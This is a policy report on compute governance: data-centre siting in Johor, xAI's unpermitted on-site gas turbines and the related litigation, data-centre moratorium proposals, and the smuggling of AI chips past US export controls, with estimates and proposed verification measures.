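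Queues for grid connections and local opposition make it harder for companies to move data-centre projects elsewhere. JLL estimates that 57% of data-centre projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, for reasons including residents' objections, grid connections and equipment. Companies also have to judge whether a host government's policy will last, as the miners who moved to Kazakhstan found.

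### What jurisdiction over compute gives a state

A state has territorial jurisdiction over whatever is located in its territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call this the most enforceable form of jurisdiction, and one that small states have as well as large ones. A government with AI data centres on its territory could, for example, require an audit of a developer's algorithm and data before training begins.

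Few governments were in that position when Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large American and Chinese cloud providers in October 2023. The providers had AI chips in 30 countries, and the United States and China hosted almost half of the 101 cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) that offered them. Only 15 other countries, including Singapore, had the A100 or H100 chips best suited to training. Malaysia had one region with AI chips, and these were V100s, a model from 2017. The study counted regions rather than chips and left out private clusters, so it could have missed a site built for one tenant. Even so, Malaysia's position has changed greatly in three years, and a compute control would now need its government's cooperation too.

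Malaysia now has territorial jurisdiction over the data centres that Singapore turned away. Other states still have legal power over the companies involved. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American law enforcement can demand data that a US company holds anywhere in the world, which would include data on Microsoft's servers in Johor. Singapore has some authority over companies registered there, such as the DayOne subsidiary that raised $283 million for its Johor campus. But a foreign state needs Malaysia's consent to inspect a data centre in Johor or cut off its power.

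Malaysia has little to gain from enforcing another country's rule on computing. AMRO estimates that Malaysia captures about 30% of the value added in building a data centre and about 70% of the value added in its operating expenses, mainly through rent and utilities. Malaysia earns that operating income as long as the machines run, whatever they compute. A foreign limit on training would cost it some of this income, and enforcing an American or Chinese rule could damage the neutrality that attracts investors from both countries. Johor's officials refuse projects over water and power use, which matter to local residents. Singapore's pause didn't require help from Johor's officials because it was meant only to save Singapore's own land and electricity. A state that wants to control what the chips in Johor compute needs leverage over Malaysia or the operators, such as the American power to require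 export licences for the chips.

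## On-site gas turbines at the Memphis and Southaven data centres

A developer that can't get enough electricity from the grid can generate its own instead of going abroad. Behind-the-meter generation produces power at the site that uses it, either on the customer's side of the utility's meter or with no grid connection. The best-documented example is xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok and now part of SpaceX. It brought gas turbines on trailers to Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and to Southaven, just across the Mississippi state line, in 2025. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the data company Cleanview, reports that xAI's turbines in the two places could generate 1,498 MW by mid-2026. That is about 33 times the power needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s.

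### How xAI powered its Memphis data centres

xAI put its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in a former appliance factory in Memphis. The city's utility could supply 8 MW at first and 50 MW after an upgrade. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which sells the utility its power, approved xAI's request for 150 MW only in November 2024. Eight megawatts would run about 5,500 H100s with overheads, and xAI was installing 100,000.

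xAI began bringing in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and switched on its first chips in early September, about four months after work began on the site. Thomas estimates that the same data centre would have opened in 2031 in northern Virginia, where a grid connection can take seven years. The company had also installed 324 MW of Tesla batteries by May 2025, because the power draw of a training run rises and falls faster than a turbine can adjust.

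Much of what outsiders know about the turbines comes from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that sued xAI in April 2026. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) relies on aerial photographs and on emails that xAI's consultants sent to Mississippi's environmental regulator. The table adds two later turbine counts. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) took its figure from court filings. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech accepted the July figure in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*.

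| Date | Site | Temporary turbines | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | 16 | about 105 MW |
| March 2025 | Memphis | 35 | 421 MW |
| September 2025 | Southaven | 18 | about 400 MW |
| December 2025 | Southaven | 27 | at least 495 MW |
| June 2026 | Southaven | 57 | no figure |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | no figure |

The Memphis turbines started up without air permits. More than 30 temporary turbines had powered the site, the Tri-State Defender reported, by the time the county health department approved 15 permanent ones in July 2025. The permit limits their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, to 87 tons a year. In December the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to end an appeal against the permit. The NAACP says an xAI executive told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1.

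### The permit dispute in Southaven

Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, is in Memphis, but the plant that powers it is about a mile away in Mississippi. On 25 July 2025 xAI wrote to Mississippi's regulator that it could run turbines there without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on its trailer, which made it "mobile", and left within twelve months, which made it temporary. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August.

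States issue most permits under the federal Clean Air Act, but each state follows a plan that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved and federal courts can enforce. Anyone building a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year must get a permit first and fit the best available pollution controls. Mississippi's plan exempts mobile sources, which the NAACP reads as cars, trains and other sources that pollute while moving. Under EPA's standard for gas turbines, a turbine counts as stationary even if it is mounted on a vehicle for portability. The NAACP also notes that Mississippi's plan has no exemption for equipment that stays less than a year.

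The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This figure comes from the plaintiffs and assumes heavy use, but it is nearly seven times the legal threshold, so emissions could be far lower and still exceed the threshold. Thirteen of the turbines lacked catalytic controls, which the NAACP says could cut their nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% or more.

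EPA ruled in January 2026 that such turbines need permits before they run, as the NAACP had argued. Nearly two weeks later, thermal drone footage showed turbines still running without permits, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP in the case. EPA did not go to court to enforce its ruling, and xAI more than doubled the number of turbines over the following six months.

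Meanwhile, xAI applied for a permit to build a permanent 1,200 MW plant on the same land, with 41 different turbines. The state's permit board unanimously approved the permit in March 2026. The NAACP cites emails in which staff at the EPA and the state regulator discussed a rush to finish the permit and an instruction from upper management to hurry.

### The lawsuits and the position in late 2026

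The NAACP wants the court to stop the temporary turbines until they have permits, order pollution controls, and fine xAI up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer supported the request, the governor citing "vital state and national interests". In October the Justice Department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

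On 19 October the judge, Debra Brown, refused a Justice Department bid to end the case, and on 30 October she denied xAI's motion to dismiss it. Brown accepted that the state had told xAI its turbines were exempt, but held that the state's view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not mobile sources (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or what it must do if it did.

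Mississippi had by then settled separately with the company. News From The States reported that an order of 30 July allows 13 turbines to stay beyond the original twelve months, three of them for up to five months longer. The company told the Memphis Flyer that all 69 turbines would be gone by July 2027, when the permanent plant is to replace them. It had shut down 11 by the end of August. In November the permit board upheld the permanent plant's permit after a two-day hearing, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026).

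Even if xAI loses, fines alone would have given it little reason to delay running the turbines. The NAACP makes three claims, and if each counted as one violation a day, a year of fines would total at most $136 million. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10–12 million per megawatt each year, so 495 MW could bring in about $5 billion a year. An order to switch the turbines off would have cost xAI far more than the fines, but the company had more than a year of electricity before any court considered such an order.

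The permanent plant would give residents cleaner air and xAI power for more chips, which shows that a successful air rule need not limit computing. The plant would have more than twice the generating capacity of the first 27 turbines, but its permit allows 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a quarter of what the NAACP attributes to those turbines. Pollution per megawatt would fall by about nine-tenths.

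### How much US capacity may run on its own power

Thomas counted 59 US data centres planning to generate their own power, with about 90 GW between them, more than a quarter of all planned US data-centre capacity. Developers had announced 92% of these projects since the start of 2025. Hardly any of the capacity existed by mid-2026:

| Status | Projects | On-site generation |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |
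| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Announced only | 33 | 53.3 GW |

xAI had three quarters of the operating total. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives a similar picture worldwide, with 2 GW of on-site gas running and about 114 GW planned, nearly all of it in the United States. It puts 7.5 GW under construction, far more than Thomas's table, but Thomas reaches a similar number when he counts projects where the data centre is going up and the power plant is not yet visible.

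*Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) reports that the energy research firm Enverus expects on-site plants to serve 22.5 GW of new US data-centre demand from 2026 to 2030. That is a quarter of the announced capacity in Thomas's list, but about 36% of the data-centre capacity Enverus expects the country to add.

Most of this power will come from natural gas. Developers are buying truck-mounted turbines, reciprocating engines like those on ships, and turbines rebuilt from the engines of Boeing 747s. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, account for about 14% of the equipment Thomas could identify. Some developers promise solar, wind or nuclear power, but they are almost always building gas plants first, with batteries to smooth the load. One campus in New Mexico has committed to 500 MW of renewables by 2028, compared with 2,450 MW of fuel cells.

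On-site power usually costs more than grid power because small turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity than the large ones utilities buy. AI developers can afford the difference. Crusoe, which builds data centres for OpenAI, ordered 1,210 MW of turbines for $1.25 billion, or about $1 million per megawatt. At Thomas's estimate of revenue, a data centre earns that back in five weeks, excluding installation and fuel. Even if on-site electricity cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the premium would be $438,000 per megawatt each year, or about 4% of revenue. A grid tariff would therefore have to be very large to change a developer's plans. Sichuan's surcharge on miners would likewise have been a minor expense for AI training.

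Equipment shortages limit these projects more than money does. Buyers of the largest and most efficient turbines may have to wait until the early 2030s, and only one of the projects Thomas reviewed plans to use them. Waits for smaller turbines have also grown, with some deliveries now due after 2029. The main fuel-cell maker, Bloom Energy, can produce about 1 GW a year and hopes to double that by the end of 2026. Crusoe had already bought all the turbines it could get from established suppliers, so it is also buying from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant.

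Controls on turbines would restrict AI developers less than controls on AI chips, because turbines have many more substitutes. Five manufacturers supply 94% of the equipment in Thomas's data, but a developer who can't buy a turbine can use ship engines, fuel cells or old jet engines. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips. The turbine shortage slows all developers for now, but it doesn't let any government choose which of them can build.

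### Controls that depend on the grid

The connection queue is the first control to weaken. AEP Ohio, a utility serving the area around Columbus, stopped signing agreements with new data centres from March 2023 to July 2025 while it studied how to supply 30,000 MW of expected demand. Meta and another developer, EdgeConneX, are now building 736 MW of gas generation a few miles apart in the same area. According to Thomas, Ohio turned to on-site power partly because the utility could not keep up. A 2025 state law also made on-site plants easier to build by allowing approval within 45 days, without public notice or a hearing.

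Curtailment duties, which require large customers to cut their use when power is short, have a similar weakness. Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, allowing the grid operator, ERCOT, to disconnect customers of more than 75 MW when the grid is under stress. The law also requires companies seeking a large connection to disclose their backup generators and any similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state. Neither provision applies to a site that never seeks a grid connection. Thomas thinks the law may have encouraged on-site generation in Texas, which has more of it planned than any other state.

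In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator decided that new data centres wanting a grid connection must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their demand, and must offer it to the electricity market. After a transition period, they must also cover 80% of their annual use with new Irish renewable power. A developer in Ireland therefore buys much the same equipment as xAI did, but the grid operator knows about it and can call on it. A data centre could avoid these duties by staying off the grid, but the Irish government declared in 2022 that data centres without a grid connection that run mainly on their own fossil-fuel generation would not be in line with national policy.

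When a data centre generates its own power, officials also lose the utility's continuous metering records, which show how much power the site uses and when. Only the owner then has that information, unless a permit requires the owner to report it.

These losses matter more for training than for other AI work, because a developer can save a training run's progress and resume after a power failure, whereas chatbot users notice an outage at once. Crusoe's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, uses gas turbines so that large training runs can begin before its full grid connection is ready. Many developers plan to connect later and keep their generators as backup. Meta intends to run a data centre in El Paso off the grid for its first five years. A curtailment rule might be effective there afterwards, but by then Meta could have trained several generations of models at the site.

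### Controls that still reach an off-grid site

A gas-fired data centre still needs fuel, land and an air permit. In New Mexico, the state blocked a pipeline for the OpenAI and Oracle campus with the fuel cells, and Thomas expects the campus to miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, a data centre meant to supply Microsoft has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Because of such delays, Thomas's forecast for on-site capacity at the end of 2027 ranges from 5 GW to 13 GW.

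Air permits can thus delay a data centre by months or years, but their effect depends on the officials who apply them. New Jersey held up a plant that had no permit, while Mississippi told xAI that it didn't need one. Air regulators also have no grounds to refuse a clean plant because of the model its owner wants to train, so a developer can satisfy them without changing anything about its AI. The New Mexico developers switched to fuel cells, which emit roughly 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, partly because residents objected to the original plan.

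Planning law has the same weakness, and developers can choose which state's rules they face. Five states account for 83% of planned on-site capacity, and Thomas links their popularity to gas supplies and permissive rules. In Wyoming, some developers build inside existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review. xAI placed a data centre in one state and its power plant in another, so neither state's officials had authority over the whole project.

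xAI's turbines were nonetheless very easy to see. On 31 October 2025 a photographer flew over Southaven and counted eighteen, and a thermal camera showed that at least nine were running. Satellite images from February, March and April 2026 confirmed that at least 27 were on the site, and Thomas used images from May to check the capacity at both of xAI's locations. Neighbours complained of the noise, and some filed a separate class action over lost sleep and property values. Going off the grid removed the utility's meter but added rows of hot exhaust stacks, which may make such a site easier to find than one with an ordinary grid connection. A government wanting to know where large AI clusters are would have lost little in Southaven.

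### The data-centre moratorium proposals of 2026

Several US politicians responded to the building boom by proposing pauses on new data centres. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of data centres with a peak load above 20 MW until Congress passes safeguards covering AI safety, jobs and the environment. Maine's legislature passed a pause until November 2027 on data centres of 20 MW or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. A New York bill would stop permits for data centres of that size for at least three years.

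All three proposals are based on how much power a data centre uses, whatever its source, so they would cover a site with its own turbines and be harder to avoid than AEP Ohio's pause on connections. State measures would still have trouble with a project like Colossus 2, which spans two states. If Mississippi had banned new data centres in 2025, xAI could still have built the Southaven power plant, because the data centre it served was in Tennessee. A federal law would avoid this problem by applying in both states.

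Small sites are harder for a moratorium to cover. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, a data centre just under the limit could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 90 days. A developer might also build several 19 MW buildings side by side. Whether a moratorium covered them would depend on how it treated neighbouring sites with the same owner.

The Clean Air Act offers a model for compute controls because regulators add together the emissions of equipment on adjoining land under common control. This was essential in Southaven, where the first 27 turbines averaged about 63 tons of nitrogen oxides each by the NAACP's estimate. Most or all of them would have fallen below the 250-ton threshold if regulators had considered them one at a time. A similar rule for compute would stop a developer from dividing one campus on paper to stay under a threshold. It would not catch small sites in different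 counties, which could matter if developers learn to split a training run between them.

Residents of Southaven have made the most concrete case for limits. The permanent plant could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to the permit application cited in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Hundreds of people opposed the plant at a February hearing, but the permit board approved it. A moratorium would have protected residents whatever the board decided. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez argue that a pause would also give Congress time to regulate AI before companies build much more of it.

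Developers reply that communities and the country would lose by waiting. When Mississippi approved the permanent plant, xAI promised "lasting economic growth, job creation and technology leadership", the Mississippi Free Press reported. Opponents of a moratorium also warn that construction would move abroad. Johor's growth after Singapore's pause supports that warning, although it took years and a US ban would displace far more capacity. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal tries to prevent such a move by barring exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable safeguards, so the moratorium would depend on export controls.

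A construction ban would also leave owners of existing data centres free to replace their chips. The owner of a finished 1,000 MW data centre could more than double its compute by replacing H100s with Rubin chips, without adding a building or a turbine.

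## Chips smuggled past export controls

Export controls restrict chips rather than the sites that house them. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Delivering export-controlled chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them is usually called diversion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's AI compute.

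### What the rules restrict

The controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and items destined for supercomputers in China. BIS argued that China was using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP):

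TPP = T × B

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip can handle several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted TPP in October 2023, after exporters complained that its earlier measure did not define an "operation".

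A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more can also need one if they pack enough performance into a small area. This makes it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

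Total processing performance (TPP) measures a single chip, so a buyer can partly compensate for weaker chips by buying more of them. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export rules. Its TPP is about 2,400, so it takes almost seven H20s to match one H100. Chinese companies bought nearly $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined TPP of about 220,000 H100s, before Washington began requiring licences for the chip in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

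In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on exporting somewhat older chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits cover Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, but not the newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

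The exporter may send China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers, and it must certify that the sales will not delay American orders. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. President Trump also made the H200 sales conditional on a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

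Officials still refuse by default when a Chinese company wants such chips for a data centre outside China. The January 2025 diffusion rule, which rationed chips worldwide, has not been repealed but is not being enforced, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

### Prosecutions and how the cases came to light

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other men. The prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips went to a company that had most of them sent on to China. The indictment specifically places $510 million worth in China, all from April and May 2025.

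On 8 December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) connected the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Prosecutors also accuse Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, of financing servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some of which they say have ties to the Chinese military. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Shao and another defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, are at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia of taking part, as Oreskovic notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement, Combs reported in *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims* (2026).

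Bloomberg, cited by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nvidia later put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes.

Prosecutors allege a similar discrepancy in the Super Micro case, saying the company buying the servers couldn't store or use as many as it ordered. BIS put a hold on shipments to that buyer long before the indictment became public. A cluster's need for power and space can therefore expose a buyer who has nowhere to run one. BIS guidance from May 2025 says it is a warning sign if a data centre can't confirm that it has enough power and cooling for the chips it is ordering.

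Epoch AI's list of alleged diversion through 2025 shows how far two cases outweigh the rest:

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Value at manufacturer's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | $250 million |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 | $140 million |
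| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | no figure |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | no figure |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | no figure |

Most of these are allegations, though the Hao Global figure comes from a plea deal. Epoch AI treated Super Micro's buyer and Megaspeed as separate companies with separate suppliers. The December indictment links the two cases, so some chips may appear twice in the table. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in the Super Micro figure, the total for all reported cases would fall from about 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000.

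The table omits newer cases. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company on suspicion of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Trade statistics suggest that prosecutors have found only part of the smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling on the scale of the largest cases, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

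### Estimates of the total

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers claimed an average stock of about 1,200 chips in listings for servers and about 400 in listings for separate cards. Taken at face value, the listings offered around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Its central estimate for all of 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips of all types.

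ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI then made a new estimate for both years. The table gives all three in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | no figure | no figure |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
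| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first took the reported diversion cases, discounted them for claims that might be false or chips that might not have arrived, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the likely number of sellers in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000). After an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, the median was 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on reported cases.

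The agreement between the two methods is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because both depend on uncertain guesses. The most important guess is the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI estimates at 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The three estimates are also not independent, since ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work and Epoch AI reused parts of the CNAS model.

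Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025, including the 220,000 in H20s. Across Epoch AI's range of smuggling estimates, smuggled chips would make up between about a fifth and more than half of China's total.

Chinese buyers still want foreign chips even though China makes its own. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to limits on chipmaking equipment and to software that is less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites CNAS's average estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, which is equivalent to 390,000 H200s. That is less than Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled in 2025. The same article estimates that 700,000 to 900,000 H200s could be supplied legally, which would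 add more compute than smugglers delivered in two years.

None of these estimates shows who has the smuggled chips, how many are working, or how many are in one place, as frontier training normally requires. They also leave out chips that Chinese companies legally rent abroad.

### Inspections and a chip registry

BIS can inspect a foreign data centre and compare the chips there with export records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such visits highly effective but too expensive for routine use. One inspection in the court records involved 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million to fund BIS's work on all the products it controls, which is less than a fifth of the value of the servers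 in the Super Micro case.

More inspectors would help, but inspectors can be deceived, as prosecutors say they were in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works instead of relying on labels and serial numbers. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be present. Export records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has. Currently, only certain approved data centres must keep inventories and report on them twice a year.

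BIS has no central registry that records the owner and location of each chip by serial number. If it had one, it could pick chips at random and ask their owners to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips regularly, so occasional requests should not disrupt them much. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year.

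A few random checks are enough to detect a large diversion because many chips are missing. If a share *f* of a company's chips is missing, the probability that *n* random requests include at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Megaspeed could not account for about 37% of its imports, so ten requests would have had a 99% chance of including a missing chip. It would take about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of exposing a company that had diverted only 1% of its chips. Random checks are best suited to the largest cases, which account for most of the known diversion.

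The registry is hard to keep accurate after chips change hands, and one that listed only first buyers would miss many of the sales that lead to diversion. Nvidia and server makers are liable for what a reseller does only if they know, or have reason to know, that it intends to divert the chips. Huang told senators that diversion was hard to control because it probably involved Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but BIS usually needs their government's help to examine their records.

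### Location verification and other controls on the chip

A chip could also help prove where it is. A server at a known location sends it a message, the chip answers with a cryptographic key that identifies it, and the server measures the delay. The speed of light in optical fibre sets an upper limit on the distance to the chip:

distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond over fibre. The test can therefore distinguish a chip in Singapore or Johor from one in China, though it can't reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor. A slow response proves much less, because ordinary network delays could also cause it, so officials would have to treat it as a reason to investigate.

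Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which customers can choose to use. The system would not detect chips in transit or in storage, and a determined smuggler could interfere with the measurements.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, is more cautious. It finds that location checks would produce leads and impose costs on smugglers, but have significant shortcomings that advocates have not taken seriously enough. It recommends combining the checks with physical inspections and letting companies test different methods before BIS requires one. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This is sensible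 because a chipmaker running them would have to report evidence against its own customers.

Other on-chip controls, such as metering, could limit what a chip does. A metered chip would count its operations and stop when it reached a licensed amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which 10,000 small security blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. H100s already contain counters that could do part of the job, but these are meant for finding faults and were not designed to resist tampering. The paper estimates that full metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. It would not affect older chips already in China.

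| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Customer checks and on-site inspections | In use |
| Inventories at certain approved data centres | In use |
| Central chip registry and random return requests | Proposed |
| Location verification by signal delay | Prototype exists; Nvidia is developing an optional version |
| Tamper-resistant metering on the chip | Research |

### The Chip Security Act and its critics

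The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism for exported AI chips within a year of becoming law. The Commerce Department could choose location verification, physical inspections or other methods. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring short notice. This is a weakness because an owner who knows the date has time to prepare.

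Nvidia's public and private positions seem to differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The prototype and Nvidia's own product are better evidence that the technology can work.

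Nvidia has also said that its chips should contain "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill does not require any mechanism that could impair a chip, such as a kill switch. That answers the concern about remote shutdown, but new software could still have security flaws, which would matter more if every exported chip had to run it.

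Delay measurements intrude less on privacy than inspections do. They give a rough location without exposing the data a chip is processing, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Foreign customers may still object to hardware that reports to a system under American control. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve trust in US technology. Customers who lost that trust would have more reason to buy from Huawei. This objection would be weaker if a neutral body ran the system and its software were open to inspection.

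Hoefer, who works in government relations, argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that location checks would burden law-abiding companies and do little to stop Chinese developers. Hoefer prefers better customer vetting, closer supervision of resellers and monitoring of cloud services. These measures would be useful, but vetting happens before a sale and can't show where a chip goes afterwards. In the Megaspeed case, a count of the chips after delivery revealed the problem.

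### What smuggling does to the controls

The controls have failed as a barrier to large training runs. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute would be enough for nine simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, each using about 32,000 H100s. In two months, one smuggling operation may have supplied nearly enough compute for one such run. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case went to China, equivalent to about 29,000 H100s at Epoch AI's ratio of compute to value for that case. Nobody has shown that a single developer received them all.

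Export controls do raise prices: Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, the H100s for one such run would cost $1.2 to $1.6 billion instead of $800 million. An extra $400 million or more would stop a small company and make a large one hesitate, but a well-funded developer or a government could pay it.

The evidence that smuggling keeps clusters small is weaker. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips and described an order of 2,000 as large. Developers who buy in such quantities would struggle to assemble a frontier cluster. But the reporters were speaking to small dealers, and larger buyers have little reason to disclose their purchases. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases each involve tens of thousands of chips.

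The controls have had a clearer effect on China's total supply. Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled compute was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, roughly as much as xAI had. xAI's Colossus 2 data center now has more than twice that amount. Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more chips if they could have ordered openly from Nvidia, so the controls have partly succeeded if the goal is to slow China's AI industry as a whole.

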